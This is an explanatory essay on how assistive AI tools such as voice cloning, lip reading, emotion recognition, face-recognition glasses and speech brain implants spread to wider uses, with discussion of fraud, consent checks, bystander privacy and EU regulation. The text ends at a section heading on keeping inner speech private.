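Alexis Bogan, a young woman from Rhode Island, had no chance to bank her voice. In August 2023 surgeons removed a tumour that was pressing on her brain stem, and the operation damaged her vocal cords and tongue muscles. O'Brien (2024), in *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease*, reports that therapy restored enough speech for people to understand her in a quiet room, but friends and family still struggled elsewhere.

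Her doctors gave Voice Engine a 15-second clip from a high-school project video in which she explained how to make a pasta salad. They chose such a short clip because future patients might have only a voicemail. In April 2024 they gave her a phone app, which only she can use, that reads aloud, in her teenage voice, what she types. When she typed "ha ha ha ha", she heard something like her old laugh. She was soon using the app about 40 times a day, to order coffee, talk to her father, who has hearing loss, and speak to the children at the preschool where she works.

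The clinicians published the case in *NEJM AI* as *AI Grand Rounds* (Mirza and colleagues, 2024) and described it as a world first for Voice Engine. The case shows that 15 seconds of audio can work, but it would take many more patients to learn how often it does, or whether people keep using their clones.

Voice Engine was in general use before OpenAI sought medical applications for it. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and was using it for ChatGPT's spoken replies by September 2023. In November 2023 it offered developers six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from an actor. O'Brien reports that the search for medical applications began only in 2024, when OpenAI approached two of Bogan's future doctors, Fatima Mirza and Rohaid Ali, who had already used its chatbot to simplify consent forms. Mara Mills's phrase "assistive pretext" describes research that developers justify by its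 value to disabled people, so it does not fit Voice Engine, which OpenAI had already developed. Bogan's case did give OpenAI an appealing example of a technology that was then in the news for other reasons.

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI announced that a few partners would test Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, but that it would not release the model widely, citing the risks of imitating voices in an election year (Fortune, *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice*, 2024). Earlier that year, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. The partners had to get the original speaker's explicit approval and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also encouraged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

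OpenAI has since begun selling voice cloning under the name Custom Voices. In December 2025 it announced broader access in *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025), which recommends the feature for customer-support agents and "brand avatars". OpenAI still limits cloning from recordings to customers it considers eligible, and allows each organisation up to 20 such voices. That may be enough for a company that wants a recognisable voice on its phone line, but a hospital could clone voices for only 20 patients.

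### Cloning products that began as assistive ones

Rupal Patel's work is a better example of assistive technology moving into general use. She founded VocaliD in 2014 to sell personalised voices to people who could not speak. In *Q&A with Dr. Rupal Patel on Human and Synthetic Voices* (Peyush), she says several hundred people were using the voices every day and 28,000 volunteers around the world had contributed recordings. By then the company was also making distinctive voices for businesses, including banks' automated phone lines.

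About two years before it was sold, VocaliD added a purely commercial service, in which voice actors recorded a few hours of speech and shared the profits when the company licensed their artificial voices. VocaliD itself had taken its technology to new users for a new purpose. The AI company Veritone bought it eight years after VocaliD was founded, and Patel became Veritone's vice president of voice and accessibility. She told Posner that the social mission could never have survived without the commercial side, and said she had chosen a buyer that would not abandon disabled users. Posner was writing for her own university around the time of the sale, too early to know whether Veritone would keep serving them.

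The shift in who uses Apple's Personal Voice has been smaller. Apple describes it as a feature for people at risk of losing their ability to speak, but 9to5Mac introduced it to iPhone owners in general as something their phones could do. Using it out of curiosity does no obvious harm. These two products are weak evidence that assistive cloning generally leads to commercial cloning, and neither has a known connection with fraud.

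### Losses from cloned-voice fraud

The newest official American figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that this edition was the first to count losses involving AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, but most of those losses had little to do with copying a private person's voice.

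| AI-related complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Possible part played by cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | Fake endorsements by celebrities and executives, alongside AI-written chats |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | Calls in a manager's voice asking for a payment, alongside AI-written emails |
| Employment scams | $13 million | False voices in online job interviews |
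| Distress scams | Over $5 million | Calls that imitate a relative in trouble |

Distress scams, the crime closest to what people usually fear from voice cloning, account for less than 1% of the AI total. This figure is based on victims' reports, which don't reliably show how many calls used a clone. A frightened grandfather on a bad line may mistake an ordinary impostor for his grandson and later blame AI. Other victims never learn that AI was involved, and many don't report the crime at all.

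Estimates that try to include unreported losses are much higher. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion and losses from all online crime at $148.2 billion. Each estimate is about seven times the corresponding FBI figure. The group built its estimate on the FBI's data, so the matching ratios suggest that it multiplied the reported AI losses by a general allowance for underreporting. If so, the $6.3 billion adds no new information about AI. It also covers all AI-enabled fraud, not just fraud that uses cloned voices.

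The FBI's figures also do not record which software was used in the calls. They therefore cannot show that any criminal used a product made for patients, and criminals have little need for one.

### What consent checks stop

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) examined products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with four of the six products and met no technical check that the speaker had agreed, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, alleging that it had virtually no meaningful safeguards against fraud.

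A stronger check requires the speaker to read a given sentence aloud. OpenAI requires a recording of a fixed sentence in which the speaker claims ownership of the voice and consents to its use, and it rejects the request if the voice in the sample does not match. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from the AI model host Hugging Face, proposes using a new sentence for each request. The speaker reads it into a microphone, speech-recognition software compares the words with the text, and the cloning model starts only if they match. Because the sentence is new, an old recording of the speaker will not pass. But as Hugging Face acknowledges, an impersonator could produce the sentence with another cloning tool. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer could also remove the check.

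| Product | Check before cloning | If the person can no longer speak |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Personal Voice | The person records phrases on the device | No use, since it needs new recordings |
| ElevenLabs instant clone | The user confirms having the right and consent to clone the voice | Old recordings are enough |
| ElevenLabs professional clone | The person reads lines aloud, and software compares them with the uploaded audio | Identity and medical documents replace the reading |
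| OpenAI Custom Voices | The person reads a consent sentence, and the voice must match the sample | The public guide offers no alternative |

ElevenLabs has a stricter check for professional voice clones than for instant clones, which are less faithful. It does not let customers make a professional clone of anyone else, even with that person's permission. This protects actors who make their living from their voices, but an instant clone would be accurate enough for a scammer on a poor phone line.

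Watermarks work only after a voice has been cloned. OpenAI's partners used Voice Engine with a watermark, a hidden signal that lets software trace the audio's source. This can help an investigator, but someone who answers the phone cannot hear it. Watermarks could also cause trouble for patients such as Bogan if banks began to hang up on every caller with a synthetic voice.

### When the speaker cannot pass the check

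A check that requires speaking a phrase live depends on the person still being able to produce the voice in the recordings, which someone with ALS may be only partly able to do. Kristin Neva's husband Todd, who is paralysed below the neck and now speaks softly, had more than four hours of recordings from an audiobook and church radio spots. He passed ElevenLabs' check only after several attempts, Neva writes in *An AI voice can improve quality of life for people with ALS*. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone (PVC)?* recommends speaking in a similar style to the uploaded audio, which he could hardly do. People who use up their attempts must wait 24 hours or ask the company for help.

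People who cannot speak at all go through a manual process. The Scott-Morgan Foundation tells them to prepare a photo ID, a signed form and a doctor's letter confirming the diagnosis. It urges people who can still talk to make their clone early to avoid these extra steps. Another woman Neva quotes had to prove her identity and submit a doctor's statement that her husband's speech was unintelligible before she heard him "speak" for the first time in a year and a half.

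OpenAI foresaw the same problem in 2024. Jeff Harris, who led work on the product, told O'Brien that a tool to ensure users cloned only their own voices might be "limiting for a patient like Lexi [Bogan]". He suggested giving trusted medical providers freer access. OpenAI may arrange this privately with some customers, but its public instructions still require the spoken sentence.

One weakness of an exemption based on documents is that a passport and a doctor's letter show that a person exists and is ill, but not that the voice on an old tape is theirs or that they want a clone. A stranger would have to forge the papers, but a relative or carer may already have the real ones, along with years of family videos, and the patient may be unable to object aloud. Clinicians who know the patient could reduce this risk by asking in private whether they want a clone, using eye movements or a letter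 board for the answer, but this would take time and exclude people without a specialist nearby.

For now, such an exemption adds little to the danger from strangers, who can already make an instant voice clone just by confirming that they have consent. If companies removed that option, strangers would have more reason to forge medical papers, and the exemption would need closer supervision.

Makers could also restrict what an exempt clone can do. Bogan's doctors put hers in an app that only she can use, so a thief could not simply log in to it from another computer. Such restrictions also limit patients. Neva quotes a woman whose husband was delighted to find he could send his voice in text messages, which a clone confined to one speaking app might not have let him do.

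## Lip reading, emotion recognition and face recognition

Developers have offered lip reading, emotion recognition and face recognition to patients and disabled people, but all three can also expose bystanders. Cloning a voice requires someone to pick a speaker and find a recording, whereas a camera that interprets faces captures everyone in front of it. Many of these people did not choose the system, do not use it and may not know it is there.

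### A phrase list for patients without a voice

A patient who breathes through a tube in the neck after a tracheostomy can often move their lips but make no sound, because the air no longer passes the vocal cords. Liopa, a company that grew out of research at Queen's University Belfast, made SRAVI (Speech Recognition App for the Voice Impaired) for such patients. In June 2021, Vice's *Tech Companies Are Training AI to Read Your Lips* described how a doctor points a phone at the patient, who mouths a phrase such as "I need suction". The app compares the lip movements with a few dozen phrases and returns a result in about two seconds.

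The short list makes the problem manageable. Many sounds look alike on the lips, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" are very hard to tell apart without hearing them. Software that transcribes free speech has to choose among thousands of words at every point, whereas SRAVI only has to choose among a few dozen whole phrases. It can tell "I need suction" from "What time is it?" even if it misreads several of the sounds. But patients can say only what is on the list.

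Vice put SRAVI's accuracy at about 90%, and Liopa (2021) advertised "up to 95%". *A user evaluation of speech/phrase recognition software in critically ill patients* (Musalia and colleagues, 2023) reports lower accuracy in a test with 14 tracheostomy patients in an English critical care unit. For each recording, the app offered three phrases in order of likelihood. Its neural network put the right phrase first 75% of the time and among the three 86% of the time. These figures cover only the 516 of 616 recordings in which the phrase was identifiable, so they probably leave out some of the hardest attempts. Still, a patient who sees the wrong phrase can shake their head and try again.

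In September 2021, SRAVI was certified as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. The next month, Liopa announced its first sale, to Lancashire Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust, for use with intensive care patients.

### Keyword spotting in silent video

In November 2021 Liopa also demonstrated for the Defence and Security Accelerator, a British defence programme, how lip reading could pick out keywords in CCTV footage. Vice had reported that the aim was a tool that would let police search silent footage for the moments when people said certain words.

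Liopa always planned to serve other customers besides patients. According to TechCentral.ie's *Belfast lip-reading start-up raises $1m*, its lip-reading engine, LipRead, would mainly help voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa make fewer mistakes. *Liopa Ltd*, a page from the university's investment arm, QUBIS, describes a strategy of many applications in many markets. Liam McQuillan, Liopa's chief executive, told Vice that privacy concerns might eventually block the CCTV tool and that the company was not relying on it, but that the project was "providing funding". Mills's charge of an "assistive pretext" therefore fits Liopa poorly, because the company was open about its other markets and surveillance money may have helped to pay for the medical app.

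Like SRAVI, a keyword spotter looks for items on a short list, but it works in much harder conditions. A patient faces the phone and mouths a phrase that is certain to be on the list, while people in a street turn away, cover their mouths and nearly always say something else. In 2021 the best score on a standard test of naming single words in short video clips was 88.5%. Even a high score can leave most alerts false when the keyword is rare. If a camera on a busy square recorded people saying 100,000 words in a day, ten of which were the keyword, software that caught the keyword nine times out of ten and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand other words would produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. A patient can shake their head at a wrong guess, but people in the street can't correct the software because they don't know that anyone is reading their lips.

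Such a system could do harm even if it did not work. Fraser Sampson, then the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, told Vice that his main worry was the "chilling effect of people believing it could do what it says", which might deter them from speaking in public.

Another company, Skylark Labs, said it was already selling lip reading for surveillance. Its founder told Vice that a state power company in Punjab was trying the software to detect employees harassing each other, and that several people had bought it to monitor babysitters. He said it recognised about 50 words associated with cursing, abuse and violence. The company had published no research on its lip reading. Neither the power company nor the one private customer Vice contacted replied, so the only evidence that anyone used the software is the founder's account.

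Rodrigo Mira of Imperial College London compared his group's work on lip reading to penetration testing, in which security experts break into a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. On this view, universities bound by codes of ethics should discover what lip reading can do before other people deploy it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected that penetration testers examine a system that already exists, whereas these researchers were creating the potentially harmful system themselves. Her objection is hard to answer when a group publishes working methods. Mira replied that shutting down a laboratory would not stop bad uses, and that governments had to decide which uses to allow.

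Technical limits offer bystanders less protection than they used to. In 2018 a system from Google's subsidiary DeepMind got 41% of words wrong when transcribing full sentences from silent video. Human lip readers who watched similar clips without any context got 93% wrong. The people Vice interviewed in 2021 thought software able to follow whole conversations was years away, if it ever came. Chang and colleagues at Google reported an error rate of 12.8% on recordings of TED talks in *Conformers Are All You Need for Visual Speech Recognition* (2023). That result would not carry over to a street camera, because speakers on a stage are well lit and easy to see, but the system was transcribing unrestricted speech rather than a list of phrases.

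Liopa closed before it could use these advances. Its shareholders wound it up on 8 April 2024 because it could not pay its debts, according to The Irish News' *Liquidator appointed to Belfast lip reading technology firm Liopa* (2024). The shortfall was £1.493 million. The closure left SRAVI without the company that had certified and maintained it, but the published research remained available and could be used to build a surveillance tool.

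### Affectiva's route from autism to advertising

Emotion recognition software estimates what people feel, often from their faces. It locates points such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows, works out how the face has moved, and infers a feeling from the combination. The last step is doubtful, because software can detect a scowl correctly and still be wrong to infer anger. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people scowl on only a minority of the occasions when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

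Affectiva, the best-known company in this field, grew out of research on technology for autistic people. Its founders gave their account to Raffi Khatchadourian for *We Know How You Feel* (2015), and one of them, Rana el Kaliouby, told the story again in her memoir *Girl Decoded* (2020). El Kaliouby was teaching computers to read faces as a doctoral student at Cambridge when a listener at one of her talks told her that his autistic brother also had trouble reading faces. She trained her software on recordings of acted emotions that the autism researcher Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues had made as a teaching aid. She then joined Rosalind Picard at MIT to work on an "emotional hearing aid", a small wearable camera with software that told an autistic wearer how the other person in a conversation seemed to feel.

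Companies that sponsored the laboratory saw other uses for the software and kept asking for it. Picard and el Kaliouby founded Affectiva in 2009, and its main business became testing advertisements by watching viewers' faces through their webcams. The founders themselves had changed both the users and the purpose of the software. In el Kaliouby's account, the company was short of money in 2011 but turned down $40 million from an investor linked to an intelligence agency, because accepting would have taken it into surveillance. Picard later left and helped to found Empatica, which makes a wristband that detects seizures.

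Affectiva then moved into cars, where a camera can monitor the driver for drowsiness or distraction. Smart Eye, a Swedish company that makes eye-tracking systems for cars, bought it in 2021 for $73.5 million. Brain Power, an American company, had meanwhile returned some of the technology to its original purpose, using Affectiva's software in smart-glasses apps that coach autistic people in reading expressions.

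The emotional hearing aid raised a problem of consent from the beginning, although its wearer had a much better reason for observing people than an advertiser does. It observed whoever was talking to the wearer, and that person might have known nothing about it. People who test advertisements, by contrast, have agreed to turn on their webcams and usually get paid.

### The European ban and its medical exception

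Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except those intended for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers argued that the science is weak and that workers and students are in a poor position to refuse. Emotion recognition can still be legal in other settings. For example, a company may use it to test advertisements on volunteers, but it must tell them that the system is operating.

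The European Commission read that exception narrowly in its guidelines on prohibited AI practices (February 2025), which do not bind the courts. Therapeutic use means using medical devices with the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. An employer may not monitor general stress levels on health grounds, and a system for detecting burnout or depression among staff remains illegal. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use the exception to watch its cashiers for signs of theft.

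The ban's scope depends on what counts as an emotion. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives detecting tiredness in pilots and drivers as an example. A haulage company may therefore use a camera to detect that a lorry driver is falling asleep without relying on the exception. If it used the same camera to infer that the driver was angry, it would need a safety reason and could not use the result to decide whom to promote. The ban does not apply to a private motorist's car, because it is not a workplace.

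The emotional hearing aid is a harder case. An autistic employee who wore one in a meeting would be using it to infer colleagues' emotions at work, though only the employee has a medical reason for its use. The Commission ties therapeutic use to certified devices, so a maker would be safest certifying the aid as a medical device, which a small company may not be able to afford.

### Meta's Name Tag

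In 2021 Facebook shut down the system that recognised faces in its users' photos. That year its parent company, Meta, considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban smart glasses, but left it out because of technical problems and ethical concerns. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from February, describes how the company returned to the idea.

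An internal Meta document from May 2025 set out plans for "Name Tag", a feature that would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. Meta planned to release it first to attendees of a conference for blind people and then to the general public. The document also described the political turmoil in the United States as a good time to launch, because groups likely to attack the feature "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

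Meta did not go ahead with the conference release in 2025. After the Times published its report, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, urged federal and state regulators to block the feature (EPIC, 2026). In a letter of 17 March, senators asked how Meta would get express consent from everyone whose face the glasses captured, including people who did not use its products (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In April more than 70 groups demanded that Meta scrap the plan.

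Meta said publicly that it had not decided. Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes a statement in which Meta said that competitors offered such a product and "we do not". But in early June WIRED reported that since January Meta had been adding the necessary code to its Meta AI app, which connects the glasses to a phone. Horne (2026) noted in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that the feature did not appear to be switched on. Customers could not use the feature, so Meta's statement was literally correct, but it gave them little idea of how far the work had gone.

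According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), the code would have turned pictures of faces into "faceprints", numerical descriptions that software can compare, and checked them against a database on the user's device. It would also have cropped, indexed and stored the faces it failed to recognise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, confirmed WIRED's findings by examining the code without running it, a method that can show what a program is able to do but not whether anyone has used it that way.

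According to EFF, Meta removed the code in an update on 5 June, within two days of the report. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company denied any connection between the two. Its spokesman Andy Stone called WIRED's reporting "shoddy", and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, called it "incredibly misleading". Meta would not tell WIRED whether the feature would return, or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

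In July Bosworth confirmed in an interview that Meta was exploring face identification for its glasses. This supported WIRED's main point, and Social Media Today took it as an admission that WIRED had been right. But Bosworth described something narrower than the code WIRED had found, and he did not mention keeping strangers' faces.

Meta announced no face recognition feature at its annual product event in September, according to the list in *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), but it did announce its first glasses without a camera. On 29 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry into how Meta's glasses affect privacy and gave the company until 25 November to answer. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the senators wrote that Meta had identified the risks to bystanders before the 2021 launch and had gone ahead anyway.

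### Knowing who is in the room

Blind people have to recognise voices or ask to find out who is in a room, so someone who stays silent can listen to a conversation without their knowledge. Bosworth said that "who's in the room with me?" was the request Meta heard most often from blind people. He has a product to sell, but others with closer ties to blind users also support the idea. Mike Buckley, chief executive of the accessibility company Be My Eyes, said he had discussed such glasses with Meta for a year and called them "so important and powerful" for people with little or no vision. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, knew of no specific plan to offer them at its 2026 conference but said he would support one.

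Bosworth also mentioned veterans with brain injuries who struggle to remember whom they are talking to. He then extended the case to everyone, saying "I'd use it" and describing parties where he meets people whose names he has forgotten. So Meta expected people without disabilities to use the technology even before it had released anything.

Ariana Aboulafia, who leads work on disability rights and technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects to this use of blind people's needs. In *For Meta’s Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026), she calls accessibility a "Trojan horse" for a tool that threatens the privacy of people with and without disabilities. She quotes the American Foundation for the Blind, which called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". She accepts that some blind people find the glasses useful, and that some already use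 other apps to recognise faces, but argues that Meta takes advantage of people who have grown used to giving up privacy in return for access. She also fears that the public will blame disabled people when such products do harm.

The May 2025 document is evidence for her suspicion but does not prove it. It describes a plan to offer the feature to blind users first and everyone else afterwards, and it was plainly written with avoiding criticism in mind. But the published passages do not give the reason for choosing a blind audience, and Meta had worked for years on face recognition for blind people. People involved with the plans told the Times that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the feature to set the glasses apart from competitors' products and make their assistant more useful. A company can want this and also want to help blind people. For bystanders, the feature's effects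 matter more than the motive behind it.

### Enrolled acquaintances and open lookup

Bosworth says that blind users want to know which of the people they know are present, and that they are "not asking for a global central database of faces". The designs that Meta and others have considered differ greatly in how far they go beyond that need.

| Design | Whom the wearer could identify | Status |
|---|---|---|
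| Enrolled acquaintances | People the wearer has met with the glasses on and saved by name | Described by Bosworth in July 2026 |
| Connections | People linked to the wearer on a Meta platform | Option reported in February 2026 |
| Public accounts | Strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram | Option reported in February 2026 |
| Open lookup | Strangers whose photos a face search engine can find | Shown by two Harvard students in 2024 |

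The students identified strangers on the Boston subway without Meta's help, by combining its Ray-Ban glasses with PimEyes, a commercial face search engine. People familiar with Name Tag told the Times that it would not be a universal lookup tool like this. The public-accounts option would still let wearers identify a great many strangers. In their letter to Meta, published by ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), the advocacy groups warn that opponents of abortion could stand outside a clinic and identify everyone who entered, and that a stalker could learn the name and address of a person in the next seat.

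A small set of faces also makes fewer mistakes. The number of false matches to expect for a stranger is roughly

expected false matches = chance of a false match in one comparison × number of stored faces

Suppose the software confuses two different people once in a million comparisons. Glasses that store 200 acquaintances would misidentify about one stranger in 5,000 as an acquaintance. A service that searched 100 million faces with the same settings would find about 100 false matches for each stranger. The service could require a closer match, but it would then miss more of the right people. Or it could show the user a list of candidates to compare with the person in front of them. A blind user cannot make that comparison by eye, so glasses that store only acquaintances suit blind people, whom Meta has cited in defending the feature.

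Enrolment still leaves a problem for bystanders. To find out that a passer-by is not among the wearer's 200 acquaintances, the glasses have to detect the passer-by's face, make a faceprint and compare it with those of all 200. The effect on the passer-by then depends on whether the software deletes the faceprint at once or keeps it. The code that WIRED found would have kept unrecognised faces, which could let a wearer attach a name to a stranger later.

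Acquaintances may not have agreed to have their faces stored either. In Bosworth's example, the wearer says "this is David, remember this person", and the glasses store David's face. David doesn't have to do or say anything. A stricter design could ask him aloud for permission and delete his face data if he refused. That would be awkward at a party, and more so for a blind person who wants to know whether a colleague has come into the room, but it would give David a choice.

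### Warnings for bystanders

Bystanders currently depend on a small white light on the frame to know when the camera is recording. The glasses disable the camera if the wearer covers the light, but some people have physically altered their glasses to film in secret. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta said in July 2026 it would update the second-generation glasses to shut off the camera if they detect damage to the light. The update would make secret filming harder, but it would not help people who fail to notice the light or don't know what it means. The light also doesn't show whether software is identifying the people being filmed.

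The light could become even less informative. Meta has been working on "super sensing" glasses that would run their cameras and sensors continually to record the wearer's day. Face recognition would be central to them, for example in reminding wearers of a task when they see a colleague. According to a person involved with the plans, Zuckerberg has questioned whether the light should stay on in this mode or whether another signal should replace it.

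Aboulafia points out that blind passers-by cannot see the light. A sound would warn them, but Meta has argued that a shutter noise loud enough for people nearby to hear would be impractical.

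## Brain implants that restore speech

A speech brain–computer interface (BCI) is an implant that turns brain activity into words for people who can no longer speak clearly. Unlike face-recognition glasses, which record the people around the wearer, it records only the person who has it. One of the first people to have one soon used it for much more than speech, and at least one company hopes to eventually put implants in healthy people.

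### From brain activity to a spoken sentence

Casey Harrell, who has ALS, joined the American clinical trial BrainGate2 in 2023. The surgeon David Brandman placed four small arrays, with 256 electrodes in all, in the part of Harrell's brain that coordinates speech (UC Davis Health, *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS*, 2026). *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works.

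1. Harrell tries to say a sentence. His muscles barely respond, but the cells in his speech motor cortex still fire. The electrodes pick up the activity, and wires carry it out through his skull to a set of computers on a cart.
2. Software measures the activity at each electrode in slices of 20 milliseconds. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 speech sounds (phonemes) of American English, or none.
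3. A language model looks for words that fit those sounds and also make likely English, choosing from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he goes. When he finishes, a larger language model re-ranks the best candidate sentences.
4. He can correct the result and have a synthetic voice, modelled on his own from before the illness, read it aloud.

Training the network is awkward because nobody can hear exactly when Harrell attempts each sound. The researchers showed him sentences to say, so they knew which sounds to expect and in what order, but not their timing. Their training method adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings:

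probability of a sound sequence = sum of the probabilities of every way of fitting that sequence to the recording

The network learns by raising this total for the right sequence.

The language model then resolves many of the remaining ambiguities. If the network's output leaves it unclear whether a word began with "p" or "b", the language model will choose "pay the bill" over "bay the bill". But the mistakes that remain also tend to look like English. Harrell rated one such sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as "mostly correct".

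In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), the researchers say that the decoder occasionally mistakenly detected speech while he was asleep and produced nonsense. They classed 3,714 of about 143,000 sentences as produced while he was tired or asleep, based on the eye tracker losing sight of his eyes for at least two minutes. These errors do little harm on a bedroom screen, but would matter more if the words went straight into an email.

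### Harrell's use at home

For the first nine months, a research assistant had to set up the system and stay while the participant used it, so he had only two to four sessions a week. On day 281 after the operation, following a change to the trial's regulatory permission, his carers began doing the setup, which took about 20 minutes. He used the system on 364 of the next 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day.

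Card and colleagues report that he used the system for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and communicated 183,060 sentences. Their abstract describes all of those hours as use without researchers present, but their daily averages imply that about 300 came before day 281, when independent use began. The independent period lasted 13 months, long enough to show that the system did not depend on having an engineer in the room, though it did depend on engineers elsewhere who kept improving the software.

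| Task | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted sentences, spoken with voice | 31 | Over 99% of words |
| Prompted sentences, mouthed silently | 50 | 96.5% of words |
| His own sentences at home | 56 | 53% of sentences exactly right, 13% right after he corrected them, 26% mostly right |

Harrell's alternatives were a head-controlled mouse, at 6.3 words a minute, and an expert interpreter, at 6.8. The most publicized figure, 99%, comes from the slow, voiced test. Harrell came to prefer mouthing silently because it tired him less, so the second row is a better guide to the accuracy he could expect. Only he knew what he had meant to say in his own conversations, so Card and colleagues relied on his ratings. They report that 92% of sentences were at least mostly correct, which for Harrell meant that at least two-thirds of the words were right. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps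 man speak* (2026), a summary from the American agency that helped fund the work, gives 79% because it separately counts the sentences he repaired.

### A mouse as well as a voice

Harrell could also move a pointer by imagining that he was moving his right hand, and click by imagining that he was squeezing his fist. From day 358 he could run his own computer this way. The surgeons had placed his electrodes to pick up speech, and researchers had generally assumed that controlling a cursor would need electrodes in a different area.

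"I needed to use a computer mouse to be able to work independently," he writes in *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, a post by Harrell and Card. On an ordinary day, according to the supplement to *Long-term independent use*, he sent 20 to 30 short messages and a few longer ones, joined video calls, managed his finances and shopped. Card and colleagues report that he kept a full-time job, though he now says he consults part time.

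He used the cursor for about two hours a day on average, roughly a fifth of the 9.5 hours the system was typically on. His total computer use was higher, because he also dictated emails and documents through the speech decoder. Much of his work was talking, so work cannot be separated from speech either.

This was a goal shift without a population shift, and it clearly helped the man with the implant. The researchers made the changes, but he asked for many of them. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface for a Speech and Cursor Brain-Computer* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes twice-weekly conversations in which he reported problems and proposed features. These ranged from better tools for correcting words to a sad trombone sound that played when he said "sad trombone". The new abilities also needed limits, so the researchers set the cursor to pause whenever he looked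 at the implant's own screen, to prevent a stray signal from clicking on something on his computer.

In tests with small targets, Harrell's brain-controlled cursor conveyed more than three times as much information per second as his eye tracker, but the eye tracker was faster with large targets. He therefore used his eyes to select the big buttons on the implant's screen and used the cursor for ordinary software.

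His daily use also produced research data. Sergey Stavisky, one of the study's leaders, told UC Davis Health that, as far as the team knew, the 3,800 hours were by far the largest recording of one person's brain at the level of single neurons. The team uses the data to study how the brain produces speech and to train later decoders. Harrell agreed to take part, and the researchers have not released his recordings or transcripts. But he did not have a privacy mode, which stops the system from saving anything, until day 462, six months after he started using the implant without researchers.

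### Decoding words that a person only imagines

Harrell has to try to speak, which takes effort even when he makes no sound. A BCI that decoded inner speech, the words people say to themselves without trying to move, would be less tiring and might be faster. It might also reveal words its user meant to keep private.

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied four BrainGate2 participants, including Harrell. They first compared brain activity when participants tried to say seven short words, imagined them, heard them or read them silently. Imagining a word produced a pattern much like the one for trying to say it, but weaker.

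Three of the participants then deliberately imagined whole sentences while a decoder worked in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rate ranged from 26% to 54%. The widely quoted accuracy of 74% comes from the best session with the larger vocabulary. The sessions were short, with 15 to 29 test sentences each.

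The researchers tested whether a decoder could pick up inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, using tasks that tend to provoke it. One woman memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, a decoder could tell the directions apart better than chance in all three positions. It could not do so when she remembered only one arrow, or when she copied a line drawing, which she could picture without words. The signal grew stronger when the researchers told her to memorise the arrows verbally. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect.

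In another task, Harrell and a second participant silently counted shapes of a given colour in a crowded grid. When the researchers restricted the decoder to the numbers from one to twenty, the numbers it produced tended to rise as the counting went on. With its ordinary large vocabulary, it produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for Harrell and 2.0 for the other participant, although each count reached at least ten.

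In the last test, which came closest to reading private thoughts, participants either thought about something such as a favourite film quotation or tried to clear their minds. For Harrell, the decoder produced an average of 22 words in the first task. It also produced an average of six when he tried to clear his mind, so its output is a poor guide to what he was thinking. Most of the output was gibberish, and the researchers withheld it because they could not tell whether it reflected anyone's thoughts. The implants can pick up traces of uninstructed inner speech, but nobody has used them to transcribe a train of thought.

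Existing implants could also pick up inner speech that the user doesn't mean to share. Kunz and colleagues trained decoders only on attempted speech, as makers of speech BCIs normally do, and then tested them on inner speech. The decoders did better than chance for all three participants. A company could therefore change what an implant picks up by changing its software, without another operation.

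### Keeping inner speech private

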